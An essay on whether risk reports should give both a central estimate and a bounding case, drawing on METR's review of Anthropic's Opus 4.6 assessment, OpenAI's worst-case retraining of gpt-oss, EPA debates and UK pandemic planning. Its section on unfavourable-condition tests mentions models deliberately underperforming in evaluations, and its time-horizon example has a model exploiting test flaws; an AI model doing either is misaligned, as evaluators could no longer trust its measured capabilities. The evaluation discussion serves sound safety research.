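- Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warns that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when only the worrying ones lead to a follow-up.
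- One of the five never directly answered the question. METR's original review points out that Anthropic counted this missing answer as a "no".
- The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether a stricter safety level applied. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers.
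- Sixteen replies are few, and people may be poor judges of how AI affects their work.

The last objection comes from METR's own 2025 trial, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% slowdown probably doesn't apply to Opus 4.6, but the trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

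METR also disputes that the survey supports the rating. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But an AI system that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also used AI research as an early warning for other fields without showing that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first.

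METR nevertheless agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 in this area is very low. It bases that view largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The rating was probably right, but the published evidence was compatible with a much higher one.

Outside reviews like this are still unusual. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but made no redactions.

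### "Cannot rule out"

Under a precautionary rule, a developer applies strict safeguards unless it is confident that a model is below a capability threshold, rather than waiting, as it would under an ordinary rule, until its best guess puts the model above the threshold. The precautionary rule amounts to comparing a bounding case with the threshold, even if nobody calculates the bounding case.

Anthropic used the precautionary rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the model's measured uplift in the weapons-planning trial was still below the company's limit. OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

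The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, since poor evidence leads to stronger safeguards. But the label doesn't show how likely the model is to be above the threshold or how far above it might be. A model with a 10% chance of being above the threshold gets the same label as one with a 70% chance, if the developer considers both chances too high to dismiss. Neither company said in its announcement how sure it would have to be to rule the capability out.

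Anthropic was less strict about automated research. In February 2026, it determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage report, the main duty attached to the threshold, for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

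A precautionary classification can also lead a developer to measure less. Anthropic requires the stricter safeguards for any model at least about as capable as Opus 4, and keeps its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. The February report therefore lists Opus 4's trial result in the column for Opus 4.6, with a note that Anthropic didn't repeat the trial. Skipping the trial makes sense for choosing safeguards, because the result wouldn't have changed the decision. But it leaves the most capable model without a central estimate of its own, and a reader who misses the note will attribute an older model's uplift to it.

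### Tests under unfavourable conditions

Developers also look for high estimates by testing models in conditions that favour an attacker. Anthropic trains a version of each production model that rarely refuses requests and tests it for dangerous capabilities. The results indicate what someone could get from the production model by stealing it or finding a very effective way around its safeguards.

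OpenAI went further before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, deliberately retraining the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain them, so OpenAI could not count on the refusals it had trained into them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

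The test works like one of EPA's bounding estimates, which can rule out a risk but cannot show that one exists. Because the retrained model stayed below the threshold, the ordinary version should be below it too.

The ceiling is less secure than EPA's, however. EPA can rely on nobody drinking 50 litres of water a day, but an attacker next year may have a better retraining method than OpenAI had in 2025. A model may also deliberately underperform in tests. Anthropic found no clear evidence of this in its low-refusal version of Opus 4.6, but acknowledges that it is hard to test for directly in many areas.

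Even a perfect test of this kind bounds only what the model can do. In the simple risk model of attempts, success rates and harm per success, that capability affects only one part of the success rate. A model that answers every question about a pathogen correctly adds little risk if nobody tries to use it, or if the people who try can't do the laboratory work. Calling such a test "worst-case" can therefore mislead, since the harm may be far below what the score suggests, or far above it if many more people attempt an attack than expected.

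Anthropic (2026) assesses harm more directly in its September threat intelligence report. It defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. But the cases include only people Anthropic observed misusing AI. It may have missed the most skilled attackers, so the worst case in the report isn't an upper limit on what has happened.

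### Three time horizons for one model

METR came closer to printing several figures side by side in its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave three figures for the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Each figure used a different scoring rule, and METR did not consider any of them robust.

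Each of these figures measures a different quantity. Suppose a model finishes 60 of 100 tasks, but does 20 of the 60 by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 60% if those 20 count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% (40 of 80) if they are excluded. These rates are therefore not low, central and high estimates of one quantity. Each has its own statistical uncertainty, the highest is not a 95th percentile, and the middle one is not automatically the best guess.

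Publishing all three still shows readers how much the result depends on a choice they might have made differently. An evaluator who published only one would have hidden that choice, and a narrow confidence interval around that one result would have made it look more certain than it was.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not require developers to publish both a central estimate and a bounding case. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can express the estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The estimate can be qualitative, and the Code's examples include scores of "moderate" and "critical", so a rating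 such as "low" is an acceptable format.

The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through safety margins. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to leave a margin for the limitations of their assessments, including tests that may not have revealed everything a model can do. They explain the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A developer can therefore follow the Code while describing the risk to the public in one word and explaining the margin only in a report the public may never see.

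## Should a report give both figures?

People use risk assessments to make different decisions, and a figure that suits one can be wrong for another. Someone comparing the harms of a new AI model with its benefits needs the mean, because it gives the average harm over many such decisions. Someone who must show that a model is below a threshold needs a high figure, because a best guess just below the threshold leaves a large chance that the model is above it.

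### Two models with the same median

Suppose analysts estimate how much damage criminals would do in an average year with each of two AI models. The median is $10 million for both. Model A resembles earlier models, so the analysts are fairly sure of their estimate, but model B has new abilities and they could easily be wrong by a large multiple. If their uncertainty is lognormal, with log standard deviations of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, they get these figures:

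| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $10 million | $10 million |
| Mean | $11 million | $31 million |
| 95th percentile | $23 million | $118 million |

Each model also brings benefits worth $20 million a year. A company that compares the benefits with the median harm will release both models, and one that compares them with the 95th percentile will release neither. Only A is worth releasing, because the mean harm is below $20 million for A and above it for B. Releasing A alone gains about $9 million a year on average, while releasing both loses about $2 million.

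The mean isn't enough to decide whether a model meets a threshold, though. Suppose the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model unless it is 95% sure that the model would cause less than $50 million in damage in an average year. Both means are below $50 million, but the 95th percentile for B is $118 million, so only B needs the safeguards.

Regulators often need the two kinds of figure at different stages of one assessment. In the National Academies' *Environmental Protection Agency Program and Region Responses to Questions from the Committee*, EPA's air office says it uses simple, cautious calculations, like the bounding estimates described earlier, mostly to rule risks out. It refines them before making a company install expensive pollution controls.

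One figure is sometimes enough. NASA sets limits on astronauts' exposure to chemicals, and according to the National Academies' *Standards for Risk Assessment*, the engineers who design the spacecraft's environmental controls preferred a single value to aim for. NASA gives them a protective one, with no central estimate or range. This works because NASA has already decided how cautious to be. The readers of an AI developer's risk report, who include officials, customers and critics, have not agreed on a level of caution.

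### What readers can't work out for themselves

A reader who sees only "$10 million" can't tell whether the model is like A or like B. A reader who also has the 95th percentile can tell, and can estimate the mean too if the distribution is roughly lognormal:

s = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(s²/2)

For model B, s is 1.5 and the mean is $31 million, so the median and the 95th percentile are enough for both of the company's decisions.

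Readers also disagree about how cautious to be, which was the subject of a well-known dispute in the 1990s. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) reviewed how EPA assessed toxic air pollutants. Its committee could not agree on how EPA should choose and replace its defaults, the assumptions assessors use when they lack specific data, so the report included two opposing appendices.

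Adam Finkel, a member of the committee, argued in the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* that when scientists consider several assumptions plausible, EPA should start from the one that gives the highest risk. Other members replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but wanted it to be easier to replace them with evidence, and they wanted decision-makers to see a distribution instead of one cautious number.

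An industry group compared EPA's risk estimates to an inflated estimate of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel answered that a traveller wants an inflated estimate, because arriving ten minutes late is much worse than arriving ten minutes early.

How much to inflate it depends on how much worse. Suppose each minute late costs k times as much as each minute early, and F is the chance that the traveller arrives in time. Allowing one more minute costs her a minute of waiting with probability F, and saves her a minute of lateness, worth k, with probability 1 − F. She should keep adding minutes until these balance:

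F = k / (k + 1)

If both errors are equally bad, she should plan for the median. If lateness is three times as bad, she should plan for the 75th percentile, and if it is 19 times as bad, for the 95th. By the same reasoning, an official who bases a decision on the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size. That may be reasonable for a biological attack, but few people who choose the 95th percentile have deliberately chosen that ratio.

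Finkel's opponents thought most travellers would rather have a description than one number. In their example, the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds between 10 and 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance that the drive takes more than an hour. A traveller who thinks being late is three times as bad as being early can allow half an hour, and one who thinks it is 19 times as bad can allow up to an hour, so a single number would suit only one of them.

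Leaving out the high figure wouldn't save the analyst much work either. Finkel points out that the mean depends so heavily on the tail that nobody can calculate it without first studying high values. In one of his examples, the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, which puts the mean at 14 times the median and the 90th percentile at 19 times. With a factor of 25, the mean and the 95th percentile are almost the same, so an estimate at the 95th percentile looks very cautious but is only just high enough to avoid being too low on average.

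A bounding case needs a central estimate beside it because readers who see only the high figure have nothing to compare it with and may take it for the forecast.

### Value judgements inside the estimate

*The Perils of Prudence* (1986), by the Harvard policy scholars Nichols and Zeckhauser, had made the best-known case against cautious estimates eight years earlier. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that EPA's assessors usually gave the agency's leaders only a "plausible upper bound" for the risk of cancer, and rarely a range or a most likely value. To reach that bound, the assessors made one cautious choice after another. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals as well as malignant ones, and used the most sensitive strain of animal. They also converted doses from mice to humans by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times as high.

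An assessor could defend each of these choices as prudent. But how prudent to be is a policy question, and the officials responsible for it couldn't see how much of the final number came from caution. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate the mistake with two reading programmes, one better for poor pupils and one better for average pupils. An official who cares more about poor pupils should give their progress more weight when choosing between the programmes, rather than exaggerate how well the first one works.

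They wanted officials to use the mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice the most likely value but only about a fifth of the cautious estimate. Officials who wanted extra protection could then choose stricter rules, and everyone could see that they had done so.

Finkel replied that best estimates contain value judgements too. EPA typically had cancer results for up to four groups of rodents, such as male rats and female mice, and used the most sensitive group. Critics wanted to pool all the groups because that uses more data. However, if humans resemble the most sensitive group, pooling makes the risk estimate too low. Nobody knew which group humans resembled, so deciding whether to pool also meant deciding whether to chance underestimating or overestimating the risk.

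He also doubted that officials could add caution afterwards by applying a safety margin to a central estimate. For example, if an official multiplies the medians for both AI models by five to be safe, she gets $50 million for each, which is more than twice A's 95th percentile but less than half of B's. To choose sensible margins, she would need the high figures that the assessor left out.

Finkel's opponents argued most persuasively that if an assessment produces a single number from cautious assumptions, whoever picks the assumptions effectively sets the policy. They also thought his test for replacing a default was too strict. He wanted EPA to keep a default until scientists generally agreed that the alternative was itself at the cautious end of what was plausible. His opponents feared that this would discourage research such as the work on formaldehyde. EPA's upper estimate of the cancer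 risk at one part per million was 1.6%, but it fell to 0.28% when scientists added measurements from rats, and to 0.033% with measurements from monkeys.

The dispute was mainly about which assumptions to use, and much less about whether to print two figures. Finkel was willing to add central estimates for ranking risks, and his opponents called such estimates "helpful supplements" to upper and lower bounds. Nichols and Zeckhauser also supported reporting both. Hugh Conway, an official at the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, objected to their article in *Risk Assessment at OSHA* (1987). In their reply, they applauded OSHA for reporting its maximum likelihood estimate, the value that best fits the data, along with the upper confidence limit. They described using means as a long-term goal.

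Printing both figures answers much of the objection, because officials can see how far apart they are and decide how cautious to be. The guidance that Habicht attached to his 1992 memorandum reserves that decision for them. But the two figures don't reveal a cautious assumption they share. An assessor who counts benign tumours raises both figures, and so does an AI developer who assumes that all its safeguards fail. Readers need to be told about such assumptions separately.

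### Comparing one risk with another

Uneven caution can also put risks in the wrong order. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, one chemical is twice as dangerous as another, but assessors overstate its risk by a factor of two and the other's by a factor of ten. The safer chemical then looks two and a half times as dangerous. If a regulator bans the safer chemical and people switch to the more dangerous one, more of them will get cancer.

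Something similar nearly happened when EPA decided to cut the lead in petrol in 1985. Critics warned that refiners might add more benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk cautiously, by extrapolating from workers who had breathed far higher concentrations and applying the result to the whole US population. Its estimate for lead included only effects that researchers had documented near the exposure levels of the time, and for heart disease it counted only white men aged 40 to 59. Even so, EPA estimated that cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations, so lead still appeared to be the larger risk. If the two risks had been closer, the difference in method could have changed which one looked larger.

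*Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, published in *Resources*, argues that some worst-case estimates are less plausible than others, and that readers can't correct for this when they see only the worst cases. It considers this a better argument against worst-case estimates than the complaint that they are too high. If an estimate of 5,300 deaths from Alar, a chemical used on apples, came down to a "realistic" 530, the public might find that just as unacceptable.

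The obvious solution is for officials to use central estimates for comparisons and keep the high figures for thresholds. Finkel accepted this, and added that agencies should state how cautious their high figures are and keep that roughly constant. The four AI risk models discussed earlier set their high figures in different ways, so ranking cybercrime against bioterrorism by those figures would be meaningless.

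Even if every assessment uses the same percentile, ranking risks by their high figures moves poorly understood ones up the list. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that experts on air bags considered a twofold difference between estimates large, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100. A ranking by the 95th percentile would put carcinogens near the top partly because little was known about them, and the same would happen with new AI capabilities. Such a ranking would be a poor basis for dividing a safety budget but a fairly good one for deciding what to study next, since research on poorly understood risks is most likely to change a decision.

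The high figure can lead to the wrong choice. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine someone who must be exposed to one of two chemicals. The first has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of a risk of 1 in 1,000. A cautious assessor would recommend the first because its worst-case risk is ten times lower. But the second has an average risk of 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, and since the person either gets cancer or doesn't, only the average matters.

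The argument is weaker when many people are exposed at once. With a million people, the first chemical causes about 100 cancers a year, while the second has a 5% chance of causing about 1,000. Nichols and Zeckhauser would still choose the second, and they doubt that a thousand deaths in one disaster are worse than a thousand separate ones. They add that the question hardly matters for environmental carcinogens, which cause a few scattered cases. It matters more for an AI-assisted attack, which could overwhelm a country's hospitals or do damage the country couldn't repair. An official who wants to give large disasters extra weight needs to know how large and how likely they are, which a mean doesn't show.

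### Anchoring and the choice of percentile

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reader who sees $10 million and $118 million for model B may remember only the $118 million. The National Academies committee quotes a 1989 report on risk communication, which warned that a wide range can make a disaster seem "possible" even when all the experts consider it extremely unlikely.

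Leaving out the high figure doesn't prevent anchoring, because readers will anchor on the central one instead. For model B, that central figure could be the median of $10 million, which is less than a third of the mean. Readers can also overcorrect for high figures. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that officials who know that assessors always inflate their estimates will start to discount them and fall back on short-term politics. A central estimate at least shows officials how much to discount.

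The other danger is that an author can choose the percentile to suit the conclusion. Suppose a model passes if its high figure is below $20 million. Model A's 90th percentile is $19 million and its 95th is $23 million, so the author can make it pass or fail by choosing between them. The choice matters even more for the uncertain chemical above, whose risk is zero at the 95th percentile and 1 in 1,000 at the 96th.

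Vague terms leave room for different interpretations. In 2006, the US Office of Management and Budget proposed that federal agencies publish a "range of plausible risk estimates" whenever they quantify a risk, with central, high and low estimates for the most influential assessments. A National Academies committee agreed that single estimates can mislead, but pointed out that the proposal didn't define "plausible", so agencies couldn't know whether it meant, for example, the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The committee also objected to the use of "central" and "expected" as synonyms.

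An institution can prevent much of this by fixing one percentile for all its reports before it has any results. Authors can also print the probability of exceeding the limit, which is 8% for model A and 32% for model B, so that readers don't depend on the author's choice of percentile. Neither step stops an author from narrowing the input ranges, and outsiders can catch that only if the author publishes those ranges.

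### Alternatives to the pair

Two numbers describe a distribution well only if readers know roughly what shape it has, and some pairs are less informative than others. Suppose models C and D both have a mean of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $20 million. They look identical, but two very different lognormal distributions fit these figures. The median could be $8.8 million, with a log standard deviation of about 0.5, or it could be only $0.2 million, with a log standard deviation of about 2.8. If C has the first distribution and D the second, these are the chances that the damage in an average year exceeds various amounts:

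| Damage above | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 87% | 13% |
| $20 million | 5% | 5% |
| $50 million | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| $100 million | below 0.001% | 1.3% |
| $1 billion | practically zero | 0.1% |

Giving the median with the 95th percentile would have shown the difference, so a report that uses the mean as its central estimate should also include the median.

The table gives five points on an exceedance curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each level of harm. The curve is most useful when readers have different limits in mind, since each can look up their own. It also suits rare catastrophes, for which the median and the 95th percentile may both be zero. But the far end of the curve usually comes from an assumption about the shape of the tail, so a smooth line down to 0.1% can look well supported by data even when the analyst has none beyond the 90th percentile.

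Finkel's opponents preferred a full distribution to any single number, although they accepted in theory that the mean is the best single number for making decisions. A distribution is the strongest option for a regulator or an insurer with its own analysts, who can calculate whatever they need from it. It has to show how probable the values are, which a bare range doesn't do. An industry case study in the National Research Council report put the risk at the home nearest a plant between 1 in 10,000,000 and 3 in 10,000. The upper end is 3,000 times the lower, and an official who doesn't know which part of the range is likely can do very little with it. EPA's air office made the same point about reporting only upper and lower bounds.

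When the uncertainty is between two theories, one sentence giving both outcomes and their probabilities is clearer than any pair of percentiles. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model can't guide novices through a key laboratory step, in which case it adds almost no risk, and a 30% chance that it can, in which case expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. The median is about zero, the mean is 300 and the 95th percentile is 1,000. Neither theory predicts 300 deaths, and the median and 95th percentile don't show that the odds are 70 to 30. The whole 1994 committee agreed that an assessor shouldn't report only the mean in such a case, and Finkel criticised EPA for trying to compromise between two theories about dioxin.

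A mean with a 95% interval is a natural choice for an uplift trial, because the data support both ends and AI may have made people worse at the task. In a misuse model, the low end often adds little. For formaldehyde, for example, scientists could not rule out a risk of zero at any stage, even though the upper estimate fell by a factor of almost 50. The low end is useful, however, when it is above a limit, as in the cybercrime estimate discussed earlier.

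The last option is to give no number. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, want AI developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm where they can, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. They think this is feasible for cybersecurity, which has established methods and a record of past incidents. For risks where they consider the error bars unacceptably large, such as losing control of an AI system, they recommend describing representative scenarios and judging how far each has come about.

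In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer review the safety policies of five AI developers and argue that a company should put a number on the total risk, including risks it hasn't thought of, even if the number is a guess. They want the number published largely so that critics will say it is wrong. If the company understands the risk poorly, the estimate should have a very wide range.

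NASA's history partly supports both sides. The agency considered numerical safety goals in 1969 but rejected them, arguing that managers treat numbers as absolute judgements despite any warnings. Another reason emerged after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. According to the National Academies committee, early estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure were so high that publishing them could have ended the space programme. NASA now requires its analysts to report how uncertain their results are.

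Declining to give a number is easiest to defend when the analysts can't agree even on its order of magnitude and explain why. If they disagree but each has an estimate, they could publish the lowest, median and highest. A developer that privately uses a number to decide whether to release a model has a much weaker excuse for leaving it out of the report.

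## When has a bounding case been taken for a forecast?

Bounding cases have misled people in two ways. In 2009, when the British government published a worst-case death toll for swine flu, many people took it for a prediction. Planners may also know that such a figure isn't a prediction and still plan as though nothing else could happen. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the UK's scientific advisers did this in the first weeks of Covid-19. A dispute over a climate scenario called RCP8.5 involves both mistakes.

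### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government writes a "reasonable worst case" for every risk in its national risk assessment, as the chair of a House of Commons committee explained in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011). "Reasonable" means bad enough to prepare for, but not so unlikely that preparing would waste resources. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis, told MPs in 2010 that these scenarios are "not predictions of what will happen but of the worst that might realistically happen", as quoted in *Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021). SAGE expected most pandemics to be milder than the worst case.

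For pandemic influenza, the Department of Health led a group of experts who studied the pandemics of the twentieth century. The resulting entry in the risk assessment was marked "official-sensitive", but the public inquiry into Covid-19 has released it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* describes a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill and up to 750,000 people die. The number of deaths is 50% of about 60 million people, multiplied by a 2.5% chance of death for those with symptoms.

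Both percentages are high values, and the officials knew of no link between how easily a flu virus spreads and how ill it makes people, so multiplying them gives a result less likely than either one alone. In planning text from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials warned that combining the figures "can be misleading" and called 750,000 deaths "relatively unlikely", but they kept it as the national planning case.

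The figure of 750,000 excludes the effects of better hygiene, antiviral drugs, antibiotics and modern hospital care, according to planning guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). It is therefore the toll of a severe virus in a country that does nothing about it. The figure isn't a ceiling, because by the entry's account much more serious pandemics are possible.

The register gives each scenario two scores from 1 to 5. Pandemic influenza scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which made it a "very high" risk overall. A reader could easily conclude that 750,000 deaths were fairly likely, even though officials called that toll "relatively unlikely".

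The likelihood score depends on which event it describes. According to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the UK's response to swine flu, there were three flu pandemics in the twentieth century. Only the 1918 pandemic killed close to 2.5% of those who caught it (about 2%). On that record, the chance of any flu pandemic is about 3% a year, or 14% over five years, and the chance of one as deadly as 1918 is about 1% a year, or 5% over five years. The government's public register now gives percentages for its scores. In the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, 4 means 5% to 25% and 3 means 1% to 5%. On these rough five-year figures, a pandemic of any kind would score 4, and one like 1918 would be on the border between 3 and 4.

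The public entry gives a worst case of up to 840,000 deaths, calculated from the same percentages and a larger population. It states that this figure assumes an "unmitigated" pandemic, but gives no central estimate of deaths in a typical pandemic.

### Swine flu in 2009

A new flu virus reached the UK in April 2009. On 16 July, England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, announced a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The figure came from assuming that 30% of the UK's 62.3 million people would fall ill and that 0.35% of those who did would die.

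The government's document described the 0.35% rate as unlikely. According to a footnote in a copy of the *UK government planning assumptions*, experience abroad suggested 0.1%, but UK data could not yet rule out rates up to 0.35%. At 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 19,000 deaths.

Donaldson took great care to explain that 65,000 was not a prediction, and some newspapers reported this caveat. The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* included it in the second paragraph. The trade magazine StrategicRISK's *But British public told not to panic*, however, described the figure as both a "forecasted death toll" and a worst case in the same sentence. Hine found that, despite the caveats, the impression spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths.

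The government revised the figure twice in the next three months. *Swine flu death estimate 'reduced by two-thirds'* (2009) reported the first cut, and HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported the second.

| Date in 2009 | Reasonable worst case | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 65,000 deaths | 30% fall ill, 0.35% of them die |
| 3 September | 19,000 deaths | 30% fall ill, 0.1% of them die |
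| 22 October | 1,000 deaths | 12% of adults and 30% of children fall ill |

By March 2010, 457 people were known to have died in the UK, less than a hundredth of the July figure. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* concluded that the warnings had "proved far too pessimistic", which is how one would judge a forecast. A worst case should usually turn out too high, so one mild pandemic doesn't show that it was wrong. (News outlets made a similar mistake, on a much smaller scale, when they reported Anthropic's precautionary change of rating as an increase in risk.)

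The government's main omission was a central estimate. Hine points out that it published only the worst case, which was obviously at odds with the mild illness people saw around them. In July, nobody could have given a central estimate with much confidence. Many infected people had no symptoms, so modellers didn't know how many cases there had been and couldn't calculate what share of them died. But the government could have printed 19,000 beside 65,000, along with the word "unlikely" from its own footnote. The lower figure would have shown readers how much of the 65,000 came from one doubtful input, although it was not a central estimate either, because it still assumed that 30% of people would fall ill.

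By the end of the first wave, the modellers had enough data to produce a better figure, and Hine found that their forecasts for the second wave were very accurate. The government never used these forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on the planning assumptions.

Hine thought the UK's response was good overall, but she made several recommendations about these figures:

- A working group should review how the government calculates planning scenarios and how it uses them in public.
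- Health departments should reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", because people easily misunderstand it.
- SAGE should regularly release its forecasts, and the government should publish best estimates of how far the disease will spread and how many people will die.

Some of the people Hine interviewed also objected that setting every input to its most pessimistic value compounds the conservatism of the result. Hine did not recommend a method of calculation, but she noted that everyone involved wanted to handle the figures differently next time.

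MPs on the Commons science committee reached a similar conclusion. In UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011), their chair, Andrew Miller, argued that worst cases can mislead because people think they are likely. He wanted the public to become familiar with "most probable scenarios" instead. I think Hine's version is better, because a hospital manager deciding how many ventilators to buy still needs the high figure.

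### Planning for only one outcome

Planners made the second mistake in 2009 too, though with less serious results. The national plan covered a range of pandemics, but several people told Hine that it was hard to switch from preparing for a severe one to a more proportionate response. Health workers kept tracing contacts and testing suspected cases longer than many experts thought useful.

Using the high figure was not always a mistake. Ministers ordered enough vaccine for the whole population before they knew how dangerous the virus was. With hindsight they bought too much, but Hine did not criticise them. She accepted the argument that the vaccine was insurance, and found that it would have been good value if the virus had been severe.

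The government also asked local planners to prepare for less than the full worst case. According to guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), they should aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, while 750,000 deaths would need national support. In May 2009, they were not ready even for that lower range. Hine warned that the national plan should not imply that officials could cope with many thousands more deaths than they could.

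### Birch on the start of Covid-19

SAGE based its first worst case for Covid-19 on the one for influenza, in which the virus infects 80% of the population in about nine weeks and kills 1% of those infected, or roughly 520,000 people. The risk assessment had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, based on outbreaks such as SARS. In the edition with the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza*, its worst case was a limited number of infections among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff. Covid-19 was far worse, so that bounding case was much too low.

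Critics have often accused SAGE of not being cautious enough. Birch argues that its main mistake was relying too heavily on one set of worst-case assumptions:

1. The UK's planners believed that if they prepared for the reasonable worst case, they would also be ready for anything milder.
2. In SAGE's worst case, no vaccine, treatment or effective contact tracing would arrive in time. The advisers also assumed that restrictions could last only about 13 to 17 weeks and that people would then go back to their old habits.
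3. Under these assumptions, stopping the virus in the spring would only delay the epidemic until autumn, when hospitals are busier. So the advisers preferred to slow it down. On 5 March 2020, they supported isolating people with symptoms and their households, and shielding vulnerable people about two weeks later.
4. If any of these assumptions was false, stopping the virus early would be much better. The plan that suited the worst case could therefore be a bad one in a milder case.

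Some invented death tolls show how this can happen:

| | Slow the virus | Stop the virus |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccine arrives | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| A vaccine arrives within a year | 250,000 | 60,000 |

A planner who looks only at the first row will choose to slow the virus. Compared with stopping it, this leads to 50,000 fewer deaths if no vaccine arrives but 190,000 more if one does. Stopping the virus is better on average if the chance of a vaccine is above 21% (50,000 divided by 240,000). The planner only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure. A single worst case leaves out this probability.

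SAGE was also too optimistic in some of its assumptions. It assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nobody took precautions, although published estimates at the time included 2.7 and a range from 4.7 to 6.6. It also expected monitoring to provide evidence of an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before the peak, which made it seem safe to wait. Later modelling suggests that 20,000 to 28,000 people in England had been infected by 2 March, and about two million by 23 March, when the national lockdown began.

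The advice changed on 16 March, when SAGE discussed a new paper from Imperial College London. The paper modelled closing schools for about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which SAGE had apparently not treated as a serious option before. Once the modellers allowed for the possibility of a vaccine, suppression looked like the only workable strategy.

Birch makes four proposals:

- In a grave emergency, advisers may recommend one specific policy if they have good reason to think that nothing else will reliably prevent a catastrophe. Normally they should set out the options and leave the choice to elected politicians.
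- To show how bad things could get, advisers should use a scenario that is pessimistic about everything, including how fast the virus spreads.
- Neither that scenario nor the reasonable worst case should dominate planning. Advisers should look for policies that have acceptable results in a wide range of scenarios.
- When they recommend a policy, they should also describe the situations in which the government would seriously regret following it.

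In the UK's terrible second winter, official deaths rose from about 42,000 on 1 September 2020 to 124,000 six months later. Birch argues that this doesn't justify SAGE's original plan, because even that wave didn't infect enough people to stop the virus from spreading. The plan relied on reaching that point without a vaccine, so it would have needed a much larger epidemic.

Surprises can be bad as well as good, which is a harder problem. If a more dangerous variant had appeared before any vaccine, the government might have regretted keeping infections low. Birch accepts that no policy works in every such case and that advisers have to choose which surprises to plan for. Critics of the Imperial model also thought its assumptions were too tentative to justify the recommended policy. Birch answers that several other models, and news from Italy and China, already suggested that hospitals would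 be overwhelmed.

He relies mostly on SAGE's minutes and papers, which are good evidence of what the advisers assumed but weaker evidence of how much those assumptions influenced ministers. In *Following the Science*, Bradley and Roussos make a similar criticism of the UK's method, arguing that focusing on reasonable worst cases discards information decision-makers need and doesn't give them a coherent basis for policy.

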